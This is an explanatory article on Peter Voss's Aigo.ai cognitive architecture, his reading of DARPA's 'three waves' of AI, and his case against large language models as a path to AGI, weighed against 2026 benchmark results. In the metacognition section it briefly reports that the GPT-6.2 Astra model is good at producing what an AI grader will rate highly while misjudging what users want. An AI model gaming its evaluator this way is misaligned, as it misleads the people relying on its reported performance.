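# Aigo.ai's cognitive architecture and Peter Voss's "third wave" of AI

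## DARPA's three waves of AI and Voss's version of them

Aigo.ai is a company in Austin, Texas, that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system able to learn and do any cognitive task that a competent human can. Its founder and chief executive, Peter Voss, thinks that the technology behind ChatGPT will not produce AGI. For about 25 years he has worked on a different approach, in which the system keeps its knowledge in a network of linked concepts and adds to that network during use. He calls this "cognitive AI" or the "third wave" of AI, a phrase he took from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA used the phrase more loosely than Voss does.

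### Voss and his companies

Voss started out as an electronics engineer. His first company moved from industrial electronics to business software and went public after seven years. He described this in a 2026 interview, transcribed in FindTube's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*. After leaving the company, he spent five years studying philosophy, cognitive psychology and earlier AI research, and in 2001 he founded his first AI company, Adaptive A.I. Inc.

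Around that time he joined several researchers who thought their field had drifted from its original goal, thinking machines, to programs for single tasks such as chess. They wrote a book together. In 2002 Voss and two of the other contributors, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, settled on "Artificial General Intelligence" for its title, according to Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. (Mlađan Jovanović, Voss's co-author, works at Singidunum University in Belgrade.)

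After about five years of development, Voss took his technology into call centres with a company named SmartAction. He said in the interview that its investors did not share his interest in AGI, and the owners sold it. He then assembled a new team, developed the system for another five years and returned to the market, again at the urging of investors. This second venture became Aigo, whose product was a business chatbot. The host of Intel's InTechnology podcast introduced it in Voss's own words as "a chat bot with a brain".

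Aigo put its commercial business on hold about 18 months before the 2026 interview, so probably in late 2024, to work only on AGI. The system its customers used is therefore different from the one now in development, although Voss says they share their core technology.

### Rules, networks and architectures

DARPA's scheme is based on an old division in the field. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules explicitly, and a program works out what follows from them. In tax software, for example, specialists turn tax law into rules, and the program applies them to one person's income. Anyone can check the steps, but somebody has to write every rule, and the program can't handle cases the rules don't cover.

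A neural network learns from examples. It consists of layers of simple calculations whose settings start out random. Engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, adjust the settings slightly to bring the two closer, and repeat this many thousands of times. They don't write rules for telling one face from another, and such rules are hard to extract from the finished network. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further for particular uses.

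Knowledge graphs come from symbolic AI. They store facts as nodes (things or concepts) and links (the relations between them). If one link records that Rover is a dog and another that dogs are animals, a program can follow both and conclude that Rover is an animal. An editor can correct one link without changing the others. The graph only stores facts, so something else has to determine what goes into it and what to conclude from it.

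A cognitive architecture specifies how memory, learning, reasoning and control work together in one mind. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), three veterans of DARPA programs writing in the *AI Magazine* special issue *DARPA's Impact on AI*, reproduce a simple one that a DARPA office used as a framework from 2002. Perception feeds a short-term and a long-term memory. One layer produces automatic responses, a second handles deliberate reasoning and planning, and a third monitors the system's own reasoning. Learning has no separate box because it happens throughout the system. The same article cites a survey that catalogued 84 cognitive architectures. The term covers so many designs that applying it to a system leaves open most questions about how that system works.

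### What DARPA meant

John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, devised the three waves. He was presenting them to researchers by September 2016, when one listener broadly agreed with them in the blog post *Three Waves of AI* (2016). The best-known version is a video talk, whose text appeared as Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, used the same scheme in her slide deck *Powerful But Limited*. She defined intelligence as an ability to process information and split it into four abilities: perceiving "rich, complex and subtle information", learning within an environment, abstracting to create new meanings, and reasoning to plan and decide. Launchbury and Prabhakar rated each wave on all four, using their own judgement rather than test scores.

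The first wave, "handcrafted knowledge", is DARPA's name for symbolic AI. Launchbury's examples were logistics planners, chess programs and the tax program TurboTax. He rated these systems well on reasoning within a narrow domain and badly on perception, and said that they could not learn or abstract. DARPA had seen the weakness in perception in its 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, which no entrant finished, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. Five vehicles finished a year later, which Prabhakar credited to a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from large amounts of sensor data.

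The second wave is "statistical learning". Its ratings are high for perceiving and learning, low for reasoning, and no better than the first wave's for abstraction. Launchbury called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One image classifier recognised a panda, but labelled the same picture a gibbon with 99% certainty after an engineer added a distortion that no person would notice. He also cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its users on Twitter. It became offensive after people sent it offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. He concluded that anyone who builds a system that keeps learning has to watch what it learns from. The same caution applies to Aigo's system, which also updates itself in use.

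DARPA called the third wave "contextual adaptation". Its systems would build "explanatory models" of the world, and Launchbury illustrates that phrase with two examples that give it rather different meanings. In the first, the system explains its output to the user. Asked why it labeled a picture a cat, a second-wave image classifier could answer only that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury wanted a system that could point to the ears, the paws and the fur.

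Launchbury's other illustration was handwriting. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read digits well, while a child may need one or two. He described a system that needs as few as the child because it contains a model of how a hand moves to form each digit. Given an unclear figure, it compares the image with its models of a four and a nine and picks the better match. This model is explanatory in a stronger sense because it describes the process that produced the data.

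Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?* (2018) objected that demanding explanations in practice means demanding ones humans can follow, which might rule out useful methods that exceed our grasp, as some computer chess strategies already do. That is a fair worry about the cat example, but it doesn't apply to the handwriting example, where a model of pen strokes is useful because it reduces the data needed, whether or not anyone asks to see the model.

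DARPA explained "contextual" in less detail. *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) describes the goal as machines that adapt to changing situations. When DARPA announced its AI Next campaign on 7 September 2018, its director, Steven Walker, said that training had to cover every eventuality, which was costly and ultimately impossible (DARPA, 2018). He wanted machines that could recognise a new situation and adjust to it.

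DARPA put more than $2 billion over several years into AI Next, its campaign to pursue the third wave, but the sum covered existing programs as well as new ones, and much of the work was not third-wave research. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page lists efforts to automate security clearances, defend machine learning against deception and cut its power consumption, alongside common-sense reasoning and "generative contextual and explanatory models". ("Generative" probably has its statistical sense here, a model of how data are produced, as with the pen strokes.) Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, said in DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* that two of the campaign's three thrusts were to make second-wave systems more robust and to find new applications for them. DARPA now marks the campaign as complete.

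### What Voss changed

Voss and Jovanović set out the three waves in two papers published a month apart in 2023. The second is *Concepts is All You Need*. Both cite Launchbury's talk. The table puts the two papers beside DARPA's own material, with dates from Highnam's *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018).

| | DARPA, 2016–2018 | Voss and Jovanović, August 2023 | Voss and Jovanović, September 2023 |
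|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | Handcrafted knowledge, 1960s–1980s: TurboTax, chess, logistics | Rule-based approaches, dominant until about 2010: Deep Blue, Watson | Rule-based, handcrafted knowledge: expert systems, Deep Blue |
| Second wave | Statistical learning, 1990s onward: face and voice recognition, AlphaGo | Neural networks with massive data, from about 2012: Go programs, ChatGPT | Statistical learning: AlphaZero, ChatGPT |
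| Third wave | Contextual adaptation, "emerging": systems that build explanatory models | Autonomous real-time learning and high-level reasoning; cognitive architectures "an obvious candidate" | Cognitive AI, autonomous contextual adaptation: cognitive architectures |
| How the waves relate | First wave still advancing; third brings the first two together | A "chronological taxonomy" | Third wave "not just a mashup" of the first two |

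The important change is in the third row. In the August paper, Voss and Jovanović describe what third-wave systems should do and then offer cognitive architectures as their own candidate. In the September paper, they credit the three waves to "a DARPA presentation" and list cognitive architectures in the third line, so a reader who saw only that paper would mistake Voss's proposal for DARPA's category.

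DARPA's and Voss's requirements overlap. Prabhakar's list of third-wave technologies includes continuous learning, which is close to the centre of Voss's program, and both sides want systems that learn from few examples and can explain themselves. But they differ in emphasis. For Launchbury, the core of the third wave is the explanatory model, which makes it possible to learn from little data. Voss and Jovanović put autonomous, real-time learning first and mention explainability last. They also write that the third wave "fully aligns" with the requirements of AGI, whereas DARPA's descriptions of the third wave do not mention AGI. Launchbury opened his talk by setting aside speculation about machines overtaking humans, and the agency's stated aim was machines that work as partners to people.

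Voss presents the waves as a succession, but DARPA's waves overlap. Voss and Jovanović conclude their August paper with a call to "shift from Second to Third Wave AI", and they date the stages accordingly: rules until about 2010, neural networks from about 2012, and cognitive AI next. Earley Information Science's summary of a podcast with Voss gives a similar sequence of symbolic systems, then big data, "and now cognitive architectures". DARPA's second wave begins some twenty years earlier than theirs and covers much more than neural networks, including the probabilistic methods that won the desert race. The first wave also continued alongside it. Prabhakar described the first wave as "still advancing and solving hard problems", and Launchbury pointed to DARPA's recent Cyber Grand Challenge, in which systems built on first-wave techniques found vulnerabilities in software. Opus Research's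 *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) concluded, for makers of chatbots, that rule-based and statistical products coexist and that the newer kind is not better for every use.

Voss did not invent the chronology. The word "wave" suggests one, Highnam's slides put end dates on the first, and DARPA called the third the "next generation" of AI. Voss and Jovanović also keep a place for language models, as a source of general knowledge for training an AGI. But Launchbury's talk suggests that the third wave would grow out of the other two, since he said that neither would be sufficient by itself and that DARPA saw "the need to bring them together". The September paper plays this down. By 2026 Voss's view was closer to Launchbury's. He now calls Aigo's design an Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture, and told his interviewer that it combines the pattern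 matching of neural networks with the logic of symbolic systems.

### Whether DARPA endorsed cognitive architectures, or Aigo

Promotional writing makes a stronger claim than Voss's papers. An article about him in Programming Insider says that DARPA "has classified this approach" as the third wave, but cites no document. None of Launchbury's talk, Prabhakar's slides and the AI Next announcement mentions Voss or Aigo, or identifies cognitive architectures as the third wave. DARPA deliberately left the choice of method open. Its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) offered small exploratory projects up to $1 million each to research what third-wave technologies "could be".

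The agency knew cognitive architectures well, which makes their absence more significant. In the 2000s it ran a large program in what it called cognitive systems. The main project, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, aimed to build an office assistant that would learn its user's habits on the job, and one of its offshoots became Apple's Siri. Brachman, Gunning and Burke's timeline shows "Cognitive Systems" and "AI Next" as separate periods, with a decade of data analytics between them. They argue that general intelligence depends on the close integration of perception, memory, learning and reasoning, a view that Voss shares. Yet they call their sample architecture "not necessarily a prescription for how to build an intelligent system", and they never equate such designs with the third wave. The closest link is the editorial framing in Interactive AI Magazine (2020), which presents their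 article as one of five that explore DARPA's three waves.

Most of what DARPA funded under the third-wave heading looks unlike Aigo. Its Artificial Intelligence Research Associate program, for instance, sought models with built-in physics and mathematics to help scientists. Its Machine Common Sense program was closer to Aigo. According to a document in the National Security Archive, one half of that program would measure models against milestones in cognitive development, and the other would build a store of common-sense knowledge by reading the web. Voss similarly teaches his system in stages modelled on childhood and relies on a knowledge store, but Aigo aims to combine in one machine what DARPA split between two research tracks.

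### Other claimants to the third wave

Several groups with other designs use the same label. Intel has used both of Voss's terms, "cognitive AI" and "the third wave of AI", for research that attaches stores of knowledge to neural networks, though it said that no single solution yet covers all the problems. Academic researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural pattern matching with explicit symbols and reasoning, apply the phrase to their own field, as in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020). Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021), in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, likewise expect the third wave to come from hybrid systems in which explicit knowledge connects the statistical and symbolic parts.

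DARPA later funded work in this direction through a program named Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which it has funded since fiscal year 2023, with $19 million in 2025, the program's largest year. The program tests whether deeply integrating first-wave and second-wave methods will overcome the weaknesses of both. In Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), the analyst Vincent Carchidi wrote that the third wave had yet to fully arrive and that no technique was guaranteed to bring it about. Aigo's current design is neuro-symbolic in the broad sense, so the program lends some plausibility to its general direction, but no more than it lends to all other neuro-symbolic designs, including those built around the large neural networks that Voss wants to leave behind.

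Voss can fairly cite DARPA for one premise of his argument. In 2017 the agency, a leading funder of AI research, judged that rules alone and statistics alone would both fall short, and it wanted machines that learn from little data and adapt to new situations. That judgement was about the image classifiers and chatbots of the time. Launchbury gave his talk more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so his low marks for reasoning are not evidence about the language models of 2026. Even if the gap he described still existed, Intel and the neuro-symbolic researchers could cite it as fairly as Voss can, so Voss's case for Aigo over its rivals has to rest on how its system performs.

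## Whether large language models can become generally intelligent

Voss's case against language models depends heavily on his definition of AGI. *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* defines it as a computer system that can "learn incrementally, in real time, by itself" to reliably do any cognitive task that a competent human can, including discovering new knowledge and solving novel problems. The essay is undated, but it discusses AI agents and uses GPT-4 as its example of training costs, so Voss probably wrote it in 2024 or 2025. It was online by April 2026.

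This definition covers how a system learns as well as what it can do. A model that matched every professional at every task would still not meet it if engineers had to retrain the model whenever it needed a new fact. Part of Voss's conclusion is therefore true by definition, and evidence about what models can do is relevant only to the rest. He concedes that his title "hinges on" the definition.

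In the 2026 interview that FindTube transcribed, Voss named three requirements for AGI, which he reached by asking what sets human intelligence apart from that of other animals. An AGI must learn incrementally, in real time and from limited data. It must form abstract concepts and build further abstractions on them, as people do with honour, marriage and government. It also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and control its own thinking. As an example, Voss said that while he talked he was judging what his hosts already knew and whether he had been clear.

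He also proposed a test: an AGI should pick up a new task as easily as a new call-centre employee, who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, gets some instructions and starts work, and knows when to ask a supervisor. Voss said that language models were nowhere near this. He gave the interview before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and most of the best evidence against his view comes from that model and its successors.

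### The letters of GPT

GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", and Voss objects to each word. "Generative" means that the model makes up its responses from the statistics of its training text, good and bad, which leads to hallucinations (fluent false statements). "Pretrained" means that the model is read-only once people are using it. Changing it takes another long training run, and training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Voss writes that the transformer, the network design behind these models, requires training in large batches because it relies on a form of backpropagation, which calculates how much each setting in a network contributed to an error.

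Voss's objection that large language models are "generative", meaning that they make up their output, is weaker if something checks that output. Mathematicians also make up candidate proofs and discard the ones that fail. Voss accepts that outside checks help, but thinks their benefit is limited for a model that cannot tell when it doesn't know something.

Voss's point about transformers is partly mistaken. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, whatever their design, and engineers can run it on one example at a time. But adjusting a network's settings to fit a new fact disturbs settings that older knowledge depends on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the interview, Voss called incremental learning "impossible" for language models and cited a review he had co-authored of more than 200 papers on attempts at it. If none of those attempts solved the problem, that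 would be good evidence that it is hard, but not proof that no solution exists.

Voss's strongest point is about "pretrained," and developers have two ways around it. One is the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. A model can answer questions about a manual that is placed in its window. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the window. Voss does not count either as learning. He argues that the model doesn't properly integrate or structure text in its window and so can't use it reliably, that long contexts are slow and expensive, and that the search step makes statistical errors of its own. Neither method changes the model permanently, so the model needs the text in its window again each time it has to use it.

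He is right that the model itself stays the same. Whether it can use new information reliably is something one can test.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The test is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to Voss's call-centre test, so the games test his argument more fairly than an exam would.

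People can solve all the games. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, and then improved very quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Triple the standard score, in OpenAI's own test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

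The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the July result, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the 70.3% from ARC Prize's figures. Google and Anthropic also have models at the top, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%.

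The number of moves is more informative than the scores. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. In the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. With its settings fixed, a language model learned something new in real time from less experience than a typical person needed.

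Astra's notes are also relevant to Voss's second requirement, abstract concepts. In them, Astra developed an algebraic shorthand for each game, with symbols for the objects, the lengths of mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily" vindicating, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Voss has long held a similar view. But Marcus added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike concepts such as marriage and government.

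The gap between the two set-ups gives Voss some support. At the same level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% with its past reasoning preserved and 62.7% with only its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapted set-up reached 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above the best standard score. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning, and Voss has always identified memory as the weakness. But the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so better memory can't account for all of the progress.

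### Who solves the problem

Voss has another objection, which would apply even to a perfect score. He says the intelligence in most AI is "external", because people work out how to solve a problem and then write a program that carries out their solution. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI trap", in which developers under pressure for quick results put their own ingenuity into the system when they should be giving it the ability to work things out. Voss sees the same thing in business uses of language models, where engineers write the prompts, set up the document search and add guardrails, until it is unclear how much the model contributes.

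That is a reasonable description of many chatbots, including Aigo's own commercial one, whose business rules people entered by hand. It fits the game results less well, because the adapter that raised Astra's score contains no knowledge of any game. In a further trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game, whereas people wrote Deep Blue's program. For one maze, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and for moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

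Some of the ingenuity may have come from training. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 more than a year before Astra came out, so OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games. Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about how the system works.

New mathematics is harder to explain away, since nobody can program in an unknown answer. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network where every link lies on a closed loop, one can choose a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Voss's definition of AGI includes discovering new knowledge, which a language model has now done, at least in mathematics.

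How far this carries over to other work is less certain. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, inferring that the whole has a property because a part has it. He expects models to do best where a computer can verify the answer. This is possible in mathematics and closed games, but not in much office work.

### Eight steps at 95%

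Voss argues that errors compound in office work that takes several steps. A customer-support agent may have to get information from the customer, apply a business rule, look something up and update a record. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any error ruins the job, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, an eight-step job succeeds about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), which Voss rightly calls unacceptable for even moderately critical uses.

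The overall success rate depends heavily on the accuracy of each step. At 99% accuracy per step, an eight-step task succeeds about 92% of the time, and 99.4% per step is enough for 95% overall.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. With 95% accuracy at each step, 95% of jobs would finish without a mistake if the errors all fell in the same few difficult jobs, but only 60% would if no two errors fell in the same job. Voss's 66% is near the bottom of that range.

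His other assumption, that nobody corrects an error, matters most. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches nine errors in ten and retries the step once when it catches one, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 99.3%, and all eight succeed about 94% of the time. People get through long jobs in the same way, by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

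The question therefore depends on metacognition, Voss's third requirement, for which the evidence is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote a program to test its own predictions. But Mowshowitz found that the model, which solves extremely hard problems, often misjudges what the user wanted and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This matters for metacognition because a system that checks its work against the wrong goal will accept its own mistakes as correct.

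Scores on whole tasks already include the effect of errors and recoveries along the way, so there is no need to estimate it separately. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Test designers choose difficult tasks, so an agent should do better on routine work. Still, these scores are too low to leave such a system unsupervised on comparable work, and to that extent they support Voss's claim that language models need a human in the loop.

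### A child's few million words

Voss thinks large language models won't become generally intelligent because training them is so wasteful. He says a child learns to speak and reason from a few million words, while a language model needs trillions, and that a child who has seen one picture of a giraffe can recognise other giraffes. He also contrasts the 20 watts the brain uses with the 20 gigawatts used by the data centres.

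Language models do train on roughly a million times as many words as a child learns from. But the comparison leaves out the years of sight, sound and touch that accompany a child's words, and whatever evolution built into the brain. (Voss thinks that people are born with relatively little knowledge.) It also treats two stages of learning as one. A child who can recognise giraffes after seeing only one has already spent years looking at animals. The equivalent for a language model is what it can learn after training, and by that measure Astra used fewer moves than most people. Training itself still requires enormous amounts of data. Voss points out that this makes training impossible for many specialised subjects and companies, because the documents don't exist.

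His energy figures compare one brain with machines that serve many people. Divided among a billion users, 20 gigawatts comes to 20 watts each. Comparing them on the same task is fairer, and still favours the brain by a wide margin. ARC Prize estimated that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or nearly $190 a game even if it had covered a hundred games. People were paid about $13 a game plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed, which is far more than the cost of their brains' electricity but still much less than Astra's cost per game.

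### Whether Astra is already AGI

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which is linked to the annual research conference on AGI, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either.

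The society therefore compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, to a list by Marcus and Miles Brundage of ten varied tasks, at least eight of which a system would have to complete. The society found evidence of several abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence, but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. For the imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

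It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI either, and had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Voss does not appear to have responded publicly to Astra's results. Before its release, he complained in the interview that people had "tortured to death" the term AGI, which he helped to coin.

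### Memory between conversations

The part of Voss's argument that has held up best is that large language models don't retain what they learn after a task is over. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted tests of human intelligence to score models on ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and keeping to a user's correction without a reminder.

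GPT-5 is now an old model, but Astra's success does not fill this gap. Everything Astra learned about a game was in its notes or saved reasoning, and the model itself was unchanged when the next game started. According to the companies' public descriptions, the leading models' parameters still change in training but not in conversation. New versions arrive quickly (OpenAI released GPT-6 on 2 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November), so general knowledge need not be out of date for long. But a new version won't include what its predecessor learned on the job in one company's call centre unless somebody recorded and supplied it.

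The real disagreement is over whether keeping good enough records would amount to learning. Voss says it would not, because the core model never changes. Someone who cares only about results could answer that an assistant which looks up last month's correction and applies it has, for practical purposes, learned it. That argument works for a correction, but it is much less clear that notes could hold what an accountant learns in ten years of practice, most of which she could not write down. Aigo removes this distinction by having the system think with the same store it writes to during use.

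## How Aigo's architecture is meant to work

Voss and Jovanović give the fullest public description of that store in their September 2023 paper, *Concepts is All You Need*. Much of the design had not been built when the paper was published. Voss's earlier and later writing fills some gaps in the description and shows how far the working systems have differed from the plan.

### From features to concepts

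The design starts with vectors, lists of numbers that describe the features of an object, action or concept. A vector for a face might list the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. A vector for a ball's movement might list its frequency, amplitude and speed, which distinguish bouncing from rolling. Separate software would measure these features for sight, sound and touch, and pass the results to the main system.

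The system then groups the vectors at three levels. Suppose a camera picks up the same animal many times. The vectors differ a little with the light and the angle, but they are similar enough for the system to store them as one individual, Rover. Rover resembles other individuals, and together they form the concept "dog". Dogs, cats and horses have less in common, but enough to form the category "animal".

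In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), an essay that became his chapter in the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Voss defined a concept by the range of values it allows for each feature. The ranges have soft edges, so a dog with three legs can still count as a dog. They also shift with context and the system's current goals.

Language models use vectors too, but Voss and Jovanović see three faults in those vectors. The numbers reflect which words occur together in the training text, when they should reflect features of real things. Every vector has the same length, however simple or complicated the concept. And the vectors are fixed after training, like the rest of the model. Aigo's vectors would vary in length and change during use. They would also have a "schema", which presumably means that each number has a label, such as height or speed. With these labels, Aigo could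 compare vectors of different lengths using only the features they share.

This works well for dogs and balls. It is harder to say which measurable features make up "marriage" or "honour", Voss's examples of human abstraction. He and Jovanović say vectors also underlie abstract concepts, but they don't work through an example.

### One graph for long-term and short-term memory

The system stores all the vectors in a single knowledge graph, which is its long-term memory. It keeps the graph in the computer's working memory (RAM) because recognition, learning and reasoning all have to read the graph and may change it, and Voss and Jovanović consider external graph databases too slow for that. Voss said on the Data Engineering Podcast that several lifetimes' worth of conversation and reading would easily fit. He is right about plain text, since someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 80 years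 would get through about 900 million words, or roughly 5 gigabytes. A graph takes more space than the text it came from, but ordinary computers have room for that too.

Short-term memory is whichever part of the same graph is active. The 2023 paper mentions only "suitable activation mechanisms", but Voss described them in 2002. When an input matches a node, the node becomes active and passes some of its activation along its links, which makes related nodes easier to trigger. The activation then fades. If someone mentions Rover and then says "he needs a walk", Rover's node is the obvious candidate for "he" because it is still active. The system adjusts how far activation spreads and how quickly it fades.

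The system stores a new fact directly in long-term memory, without the retraining a language model would need, and can still retrieve it after a month without use.

### Why Voss rejects separate modules

Most cognitive architectures have separate modules for functions such as memory, reasoning and learning. Voss and Jovanović accept that this is normally good engineering, but reject it for AGI because the functions depend on one another at every moment. For example, recognising a word depends on context, context depends on memory, and the result may change what the system learns next. Their design therefore has all these functions work directly on the graph. In their August 2023 paper, they say older architectures failed to catch on because of excessive modularity, inefficiency and the lack of a deep theory of learning.

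Integration sacrifices some of the benefits of modularity, which Voss's 2002 essay listed among the advantages of engineered minds over evolved ones because engineers can understand and debug separate parts more easily. In a tightly integrated system, a change to one function may disrupt any of the others. This is probably one reason Aigo's team has accumulated more than 20,000 lines of regression tests, which check that a new version responds at least as well as the old one. Voss gave that figure in the interview that FindTube transcribed.

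The design still has separate modules for the senses, which Voss would keep simple. He calls this the "Helen Hawking" model, after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Both were brilliant, so Voss concludes that an AGI could manage by viewing a computer screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Such a system couldn't explore objects by touch, as Keller could, and Voss and Jovanović concede that its lack of depth perception may be a limitation.

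### Reasoning and self-monitoring

Little has been published on inference. In a 2002 essay, Voss expected deduction to come from "selective concept activation". A question about whether Rover is an animal would activate Rover, then "dog", then "animal". Activation alone isn't enough, because Rover may also have a link to the cat he chases, and the system must not conclude that he is a cat. It has to treat an "is a" link differently from a "chases" link. The 2002 design allowed for several types of link with different behaviour, but the essay doesn't explain how they would support a proof.

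For metacognition, Voss and Jovanović borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They add that people move smoothly between the two. They also want the system to have "cognitive emotions" such as surprise, certainty, confusion and boredom, which would signal the state of its own thinking and influence both kinds of thought. For instance, confusion might lead the system to ask the user a question, and boredom might lead it to change tasks.

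The 2002 prototype design included simple self-monitoring. One of its sensors, the "system probe", reported the system's internal state and could adjust settings such as the learning rate or the tolerance for noise. This is metacognition in a limited sense, because turning down a learning rate is much easier than noticing that an argument doesn't make sense.

### Learning one item at a time

Voss's essay is most informative about learning. The prototype used a version of "lazy learning", in which a program stores examples largely unchanged and does most of its generalising when it needs an answer. If a new pattern was close enough to a stored one, the prototype merged them by what Voss called "nudging". It also deleted patterns that turned out not to matter.

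Voss did not publish a formula for nudging. But he named as an influence Growing Neural Gas, Bernd Fritzke's 1995 method for building a network that adds nodes as data arrive. Fritzke's method finds the stored vector *w* closest to the new input *x* and moves it a small fraction *ε* of the way towards it:

*w* ← *w* + *ε*(*x* − *w*)

If the stored height for a kind of dog is 50 cm, a new dog measures 60 cm and *ε* is 0.1, the stored height becomes 51 cm. The method also moves neighbouring nodes slightly and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

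If Aigo learns in roughly this way, it could avoid catastrophic forgetting, because learning about one dog wouldn't change what it has stored about tax law. *The Secret is Out*, Voss's later account of Aigo's plans, lists the current system's main mechanisms as pattern learning, matching, prediction, completion, association and generalisation, with memory, imitation and "some reinforcement learning". Voss adds that the system doesn't use backpropagation.

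The drawback is that nudging works on features already supplied by something else. Modern neural networks get much of their power from learning useful features through backpropagation, but Aigo needs another source of features. In the 2002 design, people could program the feature extractors. The 2023 paper also mentions features from machine learning as one way to describe faces, which might bring conventional neural networks back in at the edges of the system.

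### A curriculum in place of mass data

A system that learns one item at a time is sensitive to what it learns first, because later concepts build on earlier ones. Voss and Jovanović therefore want a carefully designed curriculum instead of a huge, unsorted collection of text. About half of Aigo's team are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", with backgrounds in linguistics, education or cognitive psychology. They write the lessons, which roughly follow a child's development from the age of three, and the accompanying tests. Aigo would check any common-sense knowledge it took from language models against other sources before storing it.

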